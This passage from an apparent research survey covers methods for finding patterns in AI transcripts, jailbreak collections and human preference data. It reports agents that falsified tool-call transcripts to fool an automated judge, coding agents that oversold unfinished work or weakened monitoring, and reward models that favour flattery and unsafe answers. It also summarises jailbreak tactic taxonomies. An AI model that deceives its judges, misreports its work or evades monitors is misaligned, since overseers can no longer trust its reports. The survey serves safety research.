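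The falsified tool calls are a more serious problem, because every method in this section assumes that the transcript is accurate. The agents had found a general way to obtain the flags but expected an automated judge to read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to make the transcripts show a legitimate solution. They developed a technique that displayed one command while running another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST".

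The falsification that Wijk and colleagues found was small in scale and served only to test the technique. The steps to set it up were still visible in the transcript, so a judge instructed to look for them could find them. But the investigators can't rule out more extensive falsification, since a successful case would be harder to spot. The agents mostly did not try to disguise their reasoning, and they wrote openly about fooling the scoring system. OpenAI had not set up the judge that the agents were trying to deceive.

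### User conversations

Conversations with deployed systems have no score or intended solution. They can cover any topic and may include personal details about users' health or employers. Anthropic designed Clio, the clustering method introduced earlier, to look for patterns in these conversations without its analysts having to read them.

Clio follows the same general procedure of labelling, clustering and naming as the Gemini project, but adds privacy protections. One model extracts properties from each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and another writes a title and summary for each cluster. Both are instructed to leave out personal details. Clio then drops clusters with too few conversations or too few users, which can also remove rare misuse, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information.

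Clusters can reveal misuse that no single conversation shows. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines. Each request looked harmless when read alone, so a scanner that judged conversations one at a time would probably have passed all of them. The network stood out because so many accounts made nearly the same request.

Anthropic also compared Clio's clusters with the decisions of its existing safety classifiers to find disagreements. Some clusters contained harmless conversations that the classifiers had flagged, such as job seekers asking for help with CVs, which contain personal information, or Dungeons & Dragons players asking about combat. In other clusters, the classifiers had missed content that deserved attention, for example in translation requests. A person still has to check which system is wrong, but only for the short list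 of disagreements.

Clio is mainly a tool for discovery. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from 2026, measures how often behaviours defined in advance occur when people use coding agents for real work. It covers 8,600 transcripts, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. One judge checked for overselling, which includes declaring unfinished work complete and concealing errors. Another checked for monitor evasion, where the agent weakened a monitoring or review process without the user's permission.

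| Source | Severe overselling | Severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.8% of 4,788 | 1.9% of 4,990 |
| Transluce staff | 0.1% of 3,627 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

That is roughly 90 transcripts for each behaviour in SWE-chat, and only a handful in total among Transluce's staff. The two sources differ so much that neither figure can serve as a general rate for coding agents. The models, tasks or users' instructions could differ between them.

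Rates this low also depend heavily on the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one transcript in a hundred would account for about half of the SWE-chat figures. For monitor evasion, the judge also has to decide whether the user gave permission, and the user may have given it in an earlier session or a settings file that the transcript doesn't include.

Studying real use has a clear advantage over staged tests because the agents have less reason to suspect that they are being evaluated. It also provides real examples for later study. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* proposes repeating the measurement to see whether misbehaviour becomes more or less common. Tracking this would require using the same judge throughout, or comparing each new judge with human labels.

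## Describing attack strategies in collections of jailbreaks

Some of the conversations that a chatbot's developer collects are jailbreak attempts. There may be thousands, but many use the same strategies in different words, so a language model can reduce them to a much shorter description.

The developer can use this description to check which strategies a set of tests covers. Ten thousand test prompts aren't a thorough test if nearly all of them use the same five strategies. The developer can also use the description to find strategies missing from the model's safety training and to compare new attacks with those already described.

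*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that a fixed classifier eventually becomes ineffective because attacks keep changing. It recommends retraining the classifier continuously and, optionally, adding a separate monitor for unfamiliar attacks. In *JailbreakHunter*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that developers fix the jailbreaks that people report, but malicious users often keep the ones that work to themselves. Developers therefore have to search conversations for these jailbreaks. The experts Jin and colleagues interviewed expected what such a search finds to be hard to summarise, because jailbreaks are long and varied and a summary can easily lose a crucial detail.

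### WildTeaming

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) reports an early attempt to describe attack strategies with a language model. The team started with two public chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and selected single-turn conversations in which a moderation tool had flagged the request or the reply. They gave each prompt to a small model with light safety training and kept only the prompts that got a harmful answer, which removed most undisguised requests. This left about 16,850 prompts.

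The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then read every prompt, separated the underlying request from the tactics around it, matched the tactics to known ones and defined any that seemed new. It had to quote an excerpt for each tactic. Finally, the researchers removed duplicates by clustering embeddings of the definitions rather than the names, because GPT-4 sometimes gave the same tactic very different names.

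WildTeaming found 105,438 mentions of tactics, which were grouped into 5,688 clusters. The paper concludes that chat logs contain a richer set of tactics than other sources, but far more prompts were searched from the logs. A collection of 666 jailbreaks from social platforms had slightly more tactics per prompt than the logs (6.6 compared with 6.3).

The number of clusters is also uncertain. The 500 largest contain about 85,000 of the mentions, and the others average roughly four each. Many of these small clusters may be rare tactics, but some may be common tactics that GPT-4 described in an unusual way. The counts for the two logs imply that they shared only about 740 clusters, so a third log would probably have added many new ones.

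### What the safety training achieved

WildTeaming used the tactics to build WildJailbreak, a training set of 262,000 prompts with answers. A language model rewrote harmful and harmless requests using randomly chosen tactics. The set pairs the rewritten harmful requests with refusals. It also includes the rewritten harmless ones, with helpful answers, so that a model wouldn't learn to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. Both kinds of request also appear in plain wording.

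They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples and 200,000 from WildJailbreak. In the table, the first three columns of results give the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, and the last gives the share of harmless but harmful-looking prompts that the model refused.

| Safety data in training | Plain requests | Jailbreaks from social platforms | WildJailbreak jailbreaks | Harmless look-alikes refused |
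|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the original general data | 20.8% | 49.7% | 60.4% | 1.6% |
| Earlier public safety data | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| WildJailbreak, all four types | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| WildJailbreak, plain prompts only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |

Training on plain requests gave little protection against jailbreaks, and a model trained only on harmful examples refused more than half of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Training on the full mixture avoided both problems and had little effect on general ability.

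The drop from 49.7% to 14.0% on jailbreaks from social platforms is better evidence that the training generalises than the drop to 1.7%, because WildTeaming also produced the test prompts for the latter. The comparison model trained on earlier public safety data did worse on the social-platform jailbreaks, at 27.3%, even though it had trained on jailbreaks from that collection. However, users in the chat logs may have copied some of the same jailbreaks, so the WildJailbreak model may also have seen some of the tactics in training.

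The approach has lasted. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* uses WildTeaming as its example of one of the two dominant approaches to automated red teaming (using one model to attack another to find its weaknesses).

### Measuring success and diversity

The usual measure of an attack method is its attack success rate. The name suggests the share of attacks that work, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that it usually means the share of harmful requests for which the method succeeded. If a method gets several attempts per request and only needs one success, the rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. When each attempt has a probability $p$ of working independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

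$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

With 30 attempts per request, an attack that works 10% of the time succeeds at least once on 96% of requests. An attack that works 20% of the time does so on almost 100%, so the success rate over 30 attempts barely distinguishes the two.

The judge's errors can also create false differences between target models, as in the earlier example of refusal rates. Chouldechova and colleagues add that this can happen even when the judge is equally accurate on both models, and that comparisons between attack methods have the same problem.

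The success rate also doesn't show whether a method can find more than one way past a safeguard, so the WildTeaming team added measures of diversity. They count two successful attacks on the same request as distinct if the similarity of their embeddings is below 0.75. If $\mathrm{ASR}^{@i}_{30}$ is the share of requests for which a method finds at least $i$ distinct successful attacks in 30 attempts, their main measure is

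$$\mathrm{ASR}^{\times 5}_{30} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathrm{ASR}^{@i}_{30}.$$

Suppose a method finds at least one distinct attack for 80% of requests, two for 70%, three for 60%, four for 50% and five for 40%. Its score is the average of these percentages, 60%. A method that found one attack for 80% of requests but never a second would score only 16%.

They also report how many attempts a method needs and how similar its successful attacks are to one another. The diversity measures all rely on embeddings, which reflect subject and wording as well as strategy. They may therefore count one trick set in two different stories as two distinct attacks, or fail to separate two different tricks that are worded similarly.

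### Twenty features compared with 500 clusters

Bravansky and colleagues tested whether a much shorter list could replace WildTeaming's clusters. They sampled 1,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and applied the reconstruction method described earlier. They used Mistral 7B to predict the texts because Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused to generate jailbreaks. They extracted 50 features and used the first 20.

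For the comparison, Mistral 7B wrote 30 jailbreaks for each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark of attacks on language models. For each jailbreak, it received either four features from the short list or four tactics from WildTeaming's 500 largest clusters. A fine-tuned classifier judged the replies. Both lists were tested with the same number of attempts, the same requests and the same judge, which makes the comparison much fairer than many that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise.

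| Target model | List | Success rate | Attempts to first success | Distinct successes ($\mathrm{ASR}^{\times 5}_{30}$) | Attempts for distinct successes | Similarity, first five | Similarity, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 500 clusters | 81.8% | 6.02 | 71.2% | 13.28 | 0.702 | 0.542 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 20 features | 83.6% | 9.24 | 60.6% | 13.65 | 0.705 | 0.532 |
| GPT-4o | 500 clusters | 69.2% | 10.08 | 45.9% | 14.94 | 0.710 | 0.522 |
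| GPT-4o | 20 features | 71.1% | 9.19 | 49.4% | 16.02 | 0.709 | 0.530 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500 clusters | 44.7% | 11.72 | 18.2% | 17.84 | 0.740 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 features | 44.7% | 11.96 | 20.9% | 18.64 | 0.724 | 0.514 |

The success rates are practically the same. On GPT-4o, the rates of 71.1% and 69.2% correspond to 113 and 110 requests. The difference is also three requests on Gemini, and there is no difference on Llama.

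For distinct attacks, the short list did slightly better on GPT-4o and Llama, but on Gemini its score fell from 71.2% to 60.6% and the first success took about 50% more attempts. Bravansky and colleagues suggest that uncommon attack patterns, which their method's 5% threshold had removed, work well on Gemini. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by lowering the threshold, and the same threshold did no visible harm on the other two models.

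The threshold also affects what kind of description the method can produce. Each jailbreak in WildJailbreak combines between two and seven tactics from 500 clusters. If every cluster were equally likely, each would appear in roughly 1% of the jailbreaks, well below the threshold. The 20 features are therefore probably broader descriptions that fit many tactics, rather than the 20 best tactics. Bravansky and colleagues support this with their finding that the full list describes broad narratives, settings and prompt structures. Some features may also reflect the writing style of the models that generated WildJailbreak.

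In another experiment, they gave Llama 5,000 jailbreaks and extracted 20 new features from the 536 that it didn't refuse. This list raised the success rate on Llama from 44.7% to 47.8% (five more requests) and the score for distinct successes from 20.9% to 23.3%. The improvement is small, but a developer could use the same filtering to describe the weaknesses of one model.

### What the short list leaves open

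The study shows a short list can match the average effectiveness of a long one. It is less clear how much the list itself contributed, because Bravansky and colleagues didn't compare it with 20 randomly chosen clusters or with no list. They also found that five features were enough for a high success rate, which suggests almost any reasonable list might do well with 30 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues show that a baseline without any tactics can be strong. They tried 160 plain requests 50 times each on Llama 2 7B, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. The two studies used different judges, and many of the 160 requests were hardly harmful, so the baseline would probably be lower on HarmBench.

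The number of distinct successes rose until the list reached about 20 features, then levelled off. Twenty features may be enough, but Bravansky and colleagues suspect that the embedding measure is too crude to detect further differences.

More importantly, average effectiveness is a poor measure of coverage. A defender who already blocks the 20 most common strategies most needs to know about the one that still works. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who were attacking deployed safeguards. Nineteen of the jailbreaks disguise the text of both the request and the reply. WildTeaming could easily have missed such attacks, because it started from conversations that a moderation tool had flagged and kept only prompts that worked on a small model. It also left out attacks that take several turns, and a shorter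 summary of its data can't recover any attacks it missed.

All three target models in the compression study are now obsolete, and the results for Gemini show that a list can lose variety on one model but not on another. A team that wants to use a short list today would have to repeat the comparison on its own model, preferably with attacks from recent red-teaming as well as chat logs.

### Using descriptions for detection

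More recent work has tested whether describing attacks to a model helps it recognise them. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 students attack a small Italian language model and labelled the 1,364 resulting conversations by hand. They took the labels from a taxonomy of seven families of techniques, which they had assembled from earlier research and revised as they read the conversations.

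They then gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether the user was attempting one. It recognised 65.9% without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. The taxonomy helped in 13 cases and hurt in two, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. However, all 91 conversations were jailbreaks, so the experiment couldn't show whether the taxonomy also made GPT-5 more suspicious of harmless users. WildTeaming's result for training on harmful prompts alone suggests that it could have.

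GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques. Even with the taxonomy, its recall was 0.26 for the seven families and 0.20 for the more specific techniques within them. The task was difficult because GPT-5 had to identify the techniques likely to make the model comply in its next reply, without seeing that reply. But at this recall, GPT-5 would miss most uses of the techniques in a collection.

### Dual use

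A description of an attack strategy can help developers write test attacks, but it can also help other people write real ones. It is easier to use than thousands of example jailbreaks, and a language model can turn it into new prompts.

WildTeaming acknowledges that its data can elicit harmful responses. The team planned to release the data only to researchers who accept its terms and give a valid reason for needing it. They argue that the added risk is far smaller than the benefit to safety research, which had little public training data of this kind. The training results support the claimed benefit, but the team didn't measure the added risk.

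Bravansky and colleagues say that a better understanding of large-scale attacks contributes to safety research, and they call for governance frameworks and ethical guidelines for tools like theirs. They say such tools could be misused to de-anonymise people, amplify bias and spread misinformation. They published their lists with the paper but don't discuss whether the lists could help an attacker.

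The risk of publishing a description of attack strategies probably depends on how specific the description is. The broad features of jailbreaks that are already public add little to what an attacker can find elsewhere. A list drawn only from attacks that got past one model is more sensitive, especially while people still use that model. The model's developer needs the details to fix the weaknesses, but until they are fixed, outside researchers can often work with the broad families of attacks and their success rates.

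## Finding what human preference data rewards

Preference data, which records people's choices between answers, can show what a chatbot's training rewarded. Developers use these choices to train a preference model, also called a reward model, which scores any answer. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

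Human preference data can reward a trait nobody meant to reward. If people tend to pick the longer answer, the reward model will learn to score long answers highly, and the chatbot will learn to write them. The same can happen with flattery or compliance with dangerous requests. The reward model gives each answer a single score, so developers can't tell from the score which traits raised it. Researchers therefore look for a readable list of features that predicts which answers people choose.

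### Regression on feature differences

Most of these studies share one statistical method. A judge scores both answers on each feature, often on a scale instead of yes or no. The analyst subtracts one answer's scores from the other's and fits a logistic regression to the choices. If $r_c(y)$ is the score of answer $y$ on feature $c$, and $\lambda_c$ is the coefficient of that feature, the model is

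$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\left(\sum_c \lambda_c\,[r_c(y_1) - r_c(y_2)]\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Suppose politeness has a coefficient of 0.4. If the first answer is one unit more polite and the two are equal on everything else, the probability that a person prefers it is $\sigma(0.4)$, or 60%. With a difference of two units, it is $\sigma(0.8)$, or 69%. If the first answer is one unit more polite but also one unit more repetitive, and repetition has a coefficient of −0.3, the total is 0.1 and the probability is $\sigma(0.1)$, or 52%.

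The size of a unit varies between studies. It can be one standard deviation of a score, or it can mean that one answer has more of the feature than the other, so coefficients from different studies are hard to compare directly.

A coefficient also doesn't show that a feature caused the choices, because the regression controls only for the features included in it. Suppose people prefer accurate answers, and accurate answers tend to cite more sources. If the judge scores citations but not accuracy, citations will get a positive coefficient, even if adding them to a wrong answer wouldn't make anyone prefer it.

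For a developer, though, a correlation can matter as much as a cause, because a reward model trained on these choices may learn to reward citations whether or not people cared about them.

### Features chosen by researchers

The early studies began with a list of hypotheses about what people prefer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) investigated whether human choices encourage sycophancy, the tendency of a model to seek approval, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of choices by crowd workers. They used Claude 2 to generate possible features, then merged similar ones into a list of 24, such as truthfulness, humour and agreement with the user. GPT-4 then judged which answer in each pair had more of each feature.

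The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices in 1,000 held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter preference model had reached about 72% on the same data, so the readable list captured nearly everything the large model had learned to predict. The comparison slightly favors the list, because the researchers also used held-out accuracy to tune the regression.

No single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features. People also tended to prefer truthful answers. Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis with a sixth of the data removed and with one feature hidden at a time. The broad pattern held, although authoritativeness had a stronger effect than agreement in some reruns. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on any one feature in the list, but it can't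 rule out the influence of a feature that wasn't included.

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, used a similar regression to try to make a preference model that is harder for a chatbot to exploit. They had a language model score each answer on 13 features they wrote, including readability, factuality and bias, and added the answer's length as a 14th. A regression with 14 coefficients is much less able to fit chance patterns in the data than a network with billions of weights. Two such models trained on separate halves of the data agreed with each other much more closely than two ordinary preference models did.

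Go and colleagues also used each preference model to pick the best of 16 answers written by a small language model, and had Claude 2 compare the pick with a random answer. On HH-RLHF, Claude 2 favoured the pick 81.0% of the time when GPT-3.5 had scored the features, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary preference model. The gap is partly due to GPT-3.5 being the stronger model. When both methods used the same small model, the rates were 74.2% and 58.8%. On SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, they were 58.0% and 56.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

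### How much the choices reward flattery

An answer can agree with the user without flattering them. Sharma's judge had to pick the answer that agreed better with the user's preferences, biases and beliefs, so a vegetarian recipe for a user who had asked for one would count as agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a judge that rated each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them, and separately labelled whether the user's claim was valid. On two sets of test cases, the judge matched people's judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate about 92% and 93% of the time.

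The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. Community Alignment is a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
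| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. That fits HH-RLHF fairly well but Chatbot Arena poorly, since the largest gap they list for Arena is for invalid moral claims. An Arena voter seems likely to reward a chatbot for flattering a user who describes treating a friend badly and asks for approval.

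These gaps are also raw differences. A more agreeable answer may win because it is longer or more helpful, and the comparison doesn't control for those traits. Sharma's regression did, but it didn't account for whether the user was right. A study that did both would be more conclusive than either.

Preference models sometimes reward agreement with a falsehood. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states a misconception, and tested the preference model used to train Claude 2. It scored a flattering answer above a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time. The flattering answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

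Even so, most sycophancy may not come from preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. After this stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points.

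This is strong evidence about those three models but weaker evidence about human preferences in general. Chatbots that had already had preference training may have written some of the example answers, in which case people's choices could have had an indirect effect. But Yang and colleagues show that a coefficient describes what the data reward, which can differ from what a model learns from the data.

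### Principles inferred from the choices

Researchers who test only the features they already suspect matter can't discover unexpected ones. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to propose the features instead. In constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a written list of principles called a constitution. The inverse method starts from the judgements and looks for a constitution that would reproduce them.

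The proposer reads one pair at a time, with the person's choice, and suggests principles that would explain that choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program clusters the suggestions and keeps one from each cluster. A judge then applies every principle to every pair and votes for the first answer, the second, or neither if the principle isn't relevant. The program drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs and ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

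Like the single score in model diffing, this ranking favours common principles over reliable ones. The 10% cutoff makes this worse by removing rare principles even if all their votes are correct.

Findeis and colleagues tested the finished constitution by having a language model use it to judge new pairs. This test is less informative when people's choices are conventional. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary human preferences, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without a constitution as with one, so a useless constitution might have passed too. The researchers therefore also reversed all the choices, so that the answer people had rejected counted as preferred. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time without a constitution and 66% of the time with one inferred from 65 pairs.

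The constitution clearly carried information about the choices. It also lost some, because inverting GPT-4o's usual verdicts would have matched the choices 73% of the time. The result also depends on the judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, apparently because it couldn't follow principles that went against its training.

### Features found before looking at the choices

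A proposer that sees which answer won can always invent a reason for the choice. Bravansky and colleagues avoided this by finding the features before using the choices. They ran their reconstruction method on 1,000 answers from HH-RLHF and 1,000 from SHP, and extracted 50 features from each set. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10 on every feature, and a regression predicted the choices from the ratings. The table compares their features with the 14 that Go and colleagues had written. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo favoured the preference model's pick over a random answer.

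| Features | HH-RLHF accuracy | HH-RLHF win rate | SHP accuracy | SHP win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 written by experts | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| First 5 extracted | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| First 14 extracted | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| All 50 extracted | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

With 14 features each, the experts' list was 3.4 points more accurate than the extracted features on HH-RLHF and equally accurate on SHP. With 50 features, the extracted set nearly matched the experts' 14 on HH-RLHF and was two points more accurate on SHP. That is a good result for features that no expert wrote, although it took more than three times as many.

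The win rates didn't improve with more features. On SHP, the rate fell from 68.5% with 14 features to 55% with 50, even though the larger set predicted past choices more accurately. The larger regression may have fitted noise in the Reddit votes, since the preference model that was most consistent across different halves of the SHP data used only five features. The rate may also have fallen because the candidate answers came from a small language model and probably didn't resemble Reddit comments.

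The features were also less independent of people's choices than they seem, because all 2,000 answers were ones people had preferred. A trait that people nearly always reject will be rare among preferred answers, and the method's 5% threshold could remove it. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding what people strongly dislike.

### Features of the difference between two answers

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compute an embedding of each answer in a pair, subtract one from the other, and train an SAE on the differences. The SAE has only 32 units, and about four are active for an average pair. The sign of a unit's activation shows which answer has more of the feature. GPT-5 describes each unit after reading five pairs that activate it strongly, and a judge checks the description on 300 other pairs. A regression then relates the units to people's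 choices, holding the difference in length constant.

A developer can use the first half of the method before collecting any choices. A dataset can only reveal a preference about something that differs between the answers. The answers in PRISM, a dataset about contentious topics, came from 21 different models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Those in Community Alignment differ more in content, because one model was asked for four answers with diverse values. Someone who wants to know whether people prefer secular or traditional advice can first check whether the answers vary in that way.

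Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table lists some of the features that predicted choices and the change in the probability of winning associated with each, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
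| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The preferences in the first and third rows conflict. Crowd workers on HH-RLHF preferred the chatbot to refuse violent or illegal requests, while Arena voters voted against refusals more than anything else. Jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and in the Arena, but less likely on HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets for training, which may cancel a preference that one of the datasets was meant to teach.

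The description of the refusal feature seems a little imprecise. A separate judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8% of the Arena pairs, about half as many as the feature covers. But where the feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues confirmed that one answer correctly refused a toxic request, the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

#### Relabelling the unsafe choices

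They then reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of those pairs and trained a small reward model on the corrected data. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The paper reports this increase of 37 percentage points as a gain of 37%. Chance level is 25%, so the reward model trained on the original Arena data systematically favoured unsafe answers. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark didn't change measurably.

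This experiment supports a causal claim, which a coefficient can't, because the researchers changed the choices that the feature pointed to and the reward model's behaviour changed with them. The corrected reward model was still wrong on more than half of the safety questions. A developer who tried this would also need to check for unnecessary refusals, which training on only harmful prompts had caused in WildTeaming.

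The same correction changes the Arena's ranking of chatbots. Reversing the 1,000 choices shifted the ratings of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

#### Weights for individual annotators

An average coefficient can hide disagreement among annotators. Many Community Alignment annotators rated enough conversations for Movva and colleagues to fit a separate coefficient $\beta_{j,a}$ for each annotator $a$ and feature $j$. The researchers assumed that these coefficients are normally distributed around the average $\beta_j$, with $\beta_{j,a} \sim N(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$, so the standard deviation $\tau_j$ measures how much annotators differ on feature $j$.

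Annotators disagreed most about whether responses should use paragraphs or lists. The average coefficient for paragraphs was −0.37, so most annotators preferred lists, but the standard deviation across annotators, $\tau_j$, was 0.42, nearly twice the next-highest value. Zero is within one standard deviation of that average, so a sizeable minority should have a positive coefficient, and the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

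Learning each person's coefficient for this feature from 16 conversations improved predictions of their other choices by about 1%. The gain is small, but the developer controls what the system personalises. For example, the system can give a user paragraphs without also learning which political opinions that user likes to hear.

### Different lists for the same choices

The approaches differ most in what they can discover. A list written by researchers covers only what they already suspected, but it can include features that relate an answer to its prompt, such as truthfulness or agreement with the user. Inverse Constitutional AI can propose any reason a language model would generate, and its principles tend to be general, such as answering the question directly with specifics. When Movva and colleagues ran it on the Arena data, its top ten principles included neither the preference for unsafe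 answers nor the one for formatting. Their own method finds such specific traits, but it uses only the answers, so it would probably miss sycophancy unless the answer itself showed what the user believed.

Predictive accuracy doesn't help much in choosing between the lists. On HH-RLHF, Sharma's 24 features predicted 71.3% of choices, the 14 features of Go and colleagues predicted 68.9%, and Bravansky's 50 features predicted 68.1%. The samples and judges differed, so gaps of two or three points mean little. How well the SAE predicts choices depends heavily on the dataset. On Arena data its AUC was 0.700, close to the 0.716 of a trained reward model. On HH-RLHF its AUC was only 0.587, compared with 0.789 for a reward model, perhaps because people's choices there depend more on the prompt.

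Three quite different lists therefore each predict about 70% of the same kind of choices. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they call a constitution a "non-unique" compression of the data. Suppose, for example, that in every pair the longer answer is also the more detailed one, by the same amount. A regression could give length a coefficient of 0.4 and detail 0, or the reverse, or 0.2 each, and the predictions would be identical. They would differ only for an answer that is long but lacks detail, and the dataset contains none.

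The sustainability result is a real example, since Community Alignment's annotators could dislike either talk of sustainability or irrelevant advice. A general dislike of environmentalism seems less likely because 75% of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left. But both explanations fit equally well in the examples from Movva and colleagues, where nobody had asked about the environment. One user wanted an outfit for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. A reward model that learned to penalise talk of sustainability would also mark down a good answer to a question about recycling.

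Putting two lists of features into one regression shows how far they overlap. Movva and colleagues took the top ten features from their method and from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. 43 of their 50 features and 28 of the other 50 predicted choices significantly when tested separately, but only 34 and 21 did when tested together. Some features on each list apparently carried the same information as features on the other, while many added information the other list lacked, so neither list was complete. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, Inverse Constitutional AI did better in the joint test, with eight significant features against four.

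If two explanations predict the same choice for every pair, collecting more pairs of the same kind won't show which is right. An analyst needs pairs for which they predict different choices, such as a long, empty answer against a short, detailed one, or answers about sustainability to people who asked about it. Writing a few hundred such pairs and asking people to choose would also test whether a feature such as length causes the preference.

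A developer who mainly wants to know what a reward model has learned can also build one that is easier to inspect. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) place an SAE inside the reward model and compute the score as a weighted sum of the SAE's units, so lowering a unit's weight necessarily lowers the score of every answer that activates it. The unit's plain-language label can still be wrong, and the weights describe one trained model, which may have learned only one of several rules that fit the choices.

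## Patterns the method misses, and how to test for them

An analysis can lose a pattern at any step between collecting the texts and writing the final list, and the fix depends on which step lost it.

### Rare behaviours and small samples

The formula for repeated jailbreak attempts also applies to sampling. If a behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of texts, a random sample of $n$ texts contains at least one example with probability $1 - (1 - p)^n$. For a behaviour in 1 of 1,000 transcripts, a sample of 100 has a 9.5% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about $3/p$ transcripts, or 3,000 in this case.

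One example is often not enough, because a proposer picks out recurring patterns and may discount a single odd transcript as an accident, so the table also gives the sample size needed for three examples.

| Prevalence | Chance of an example in 100 texts | Texts for a 95% chance of one example | Texts for a 95% chance of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 60 | 125 |
| 1% | 63% | 300 | 630 |
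| 0.1% | 9.5% | 3,000 | 6,300 |

Reading more texts in separate prompts only partly solves the problem. Suppose 3,000 transcripts contain three examples of a pattern, and the proposer reads them in 30 batches of 100. The chance that at least two examples land in the same batch is about 10%, so the proposer will usually encounter each one alone, as an oddity. The pattern then becomes visible only if the proposer records each oddity and the program compares them across batches.

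A stratified sample, which takes a fixed number of texts from each of several groups, can be much more likely than a random one to catch a rare pattern. Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain a certain kind of cheating, and all 10 are among the 500 runs that passed in unusually few steps. A random sample of 100 from all 10,000 would include at least one case about 10% of the time, while a random sample of 100 from those 500 runs would include one about 90% of the time.

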